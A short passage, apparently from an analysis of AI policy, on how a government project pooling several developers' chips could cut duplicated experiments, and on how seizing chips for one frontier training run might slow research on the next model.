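To replace the missing experiments, however, a government would have to pool other developers' chips as well as provide public money. This would also combine what each company had learned. Competing developers probably repeat many of one another's experiments, and Denain and Wu suggest that a company that knows what works could reproduce a leader's results for a fraction of the original cost. A pooled project might therefore need fewer experiments than the separate companies ran in total.

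The saving would be largest for methods one company had already proved and another had not. It would be smaller for new ideas, which the project would still have to test. If the government took chips for the largest run and left the rest of the leading developer's fleet unchanged, the run could stay on trend while research on the next model fell behind.
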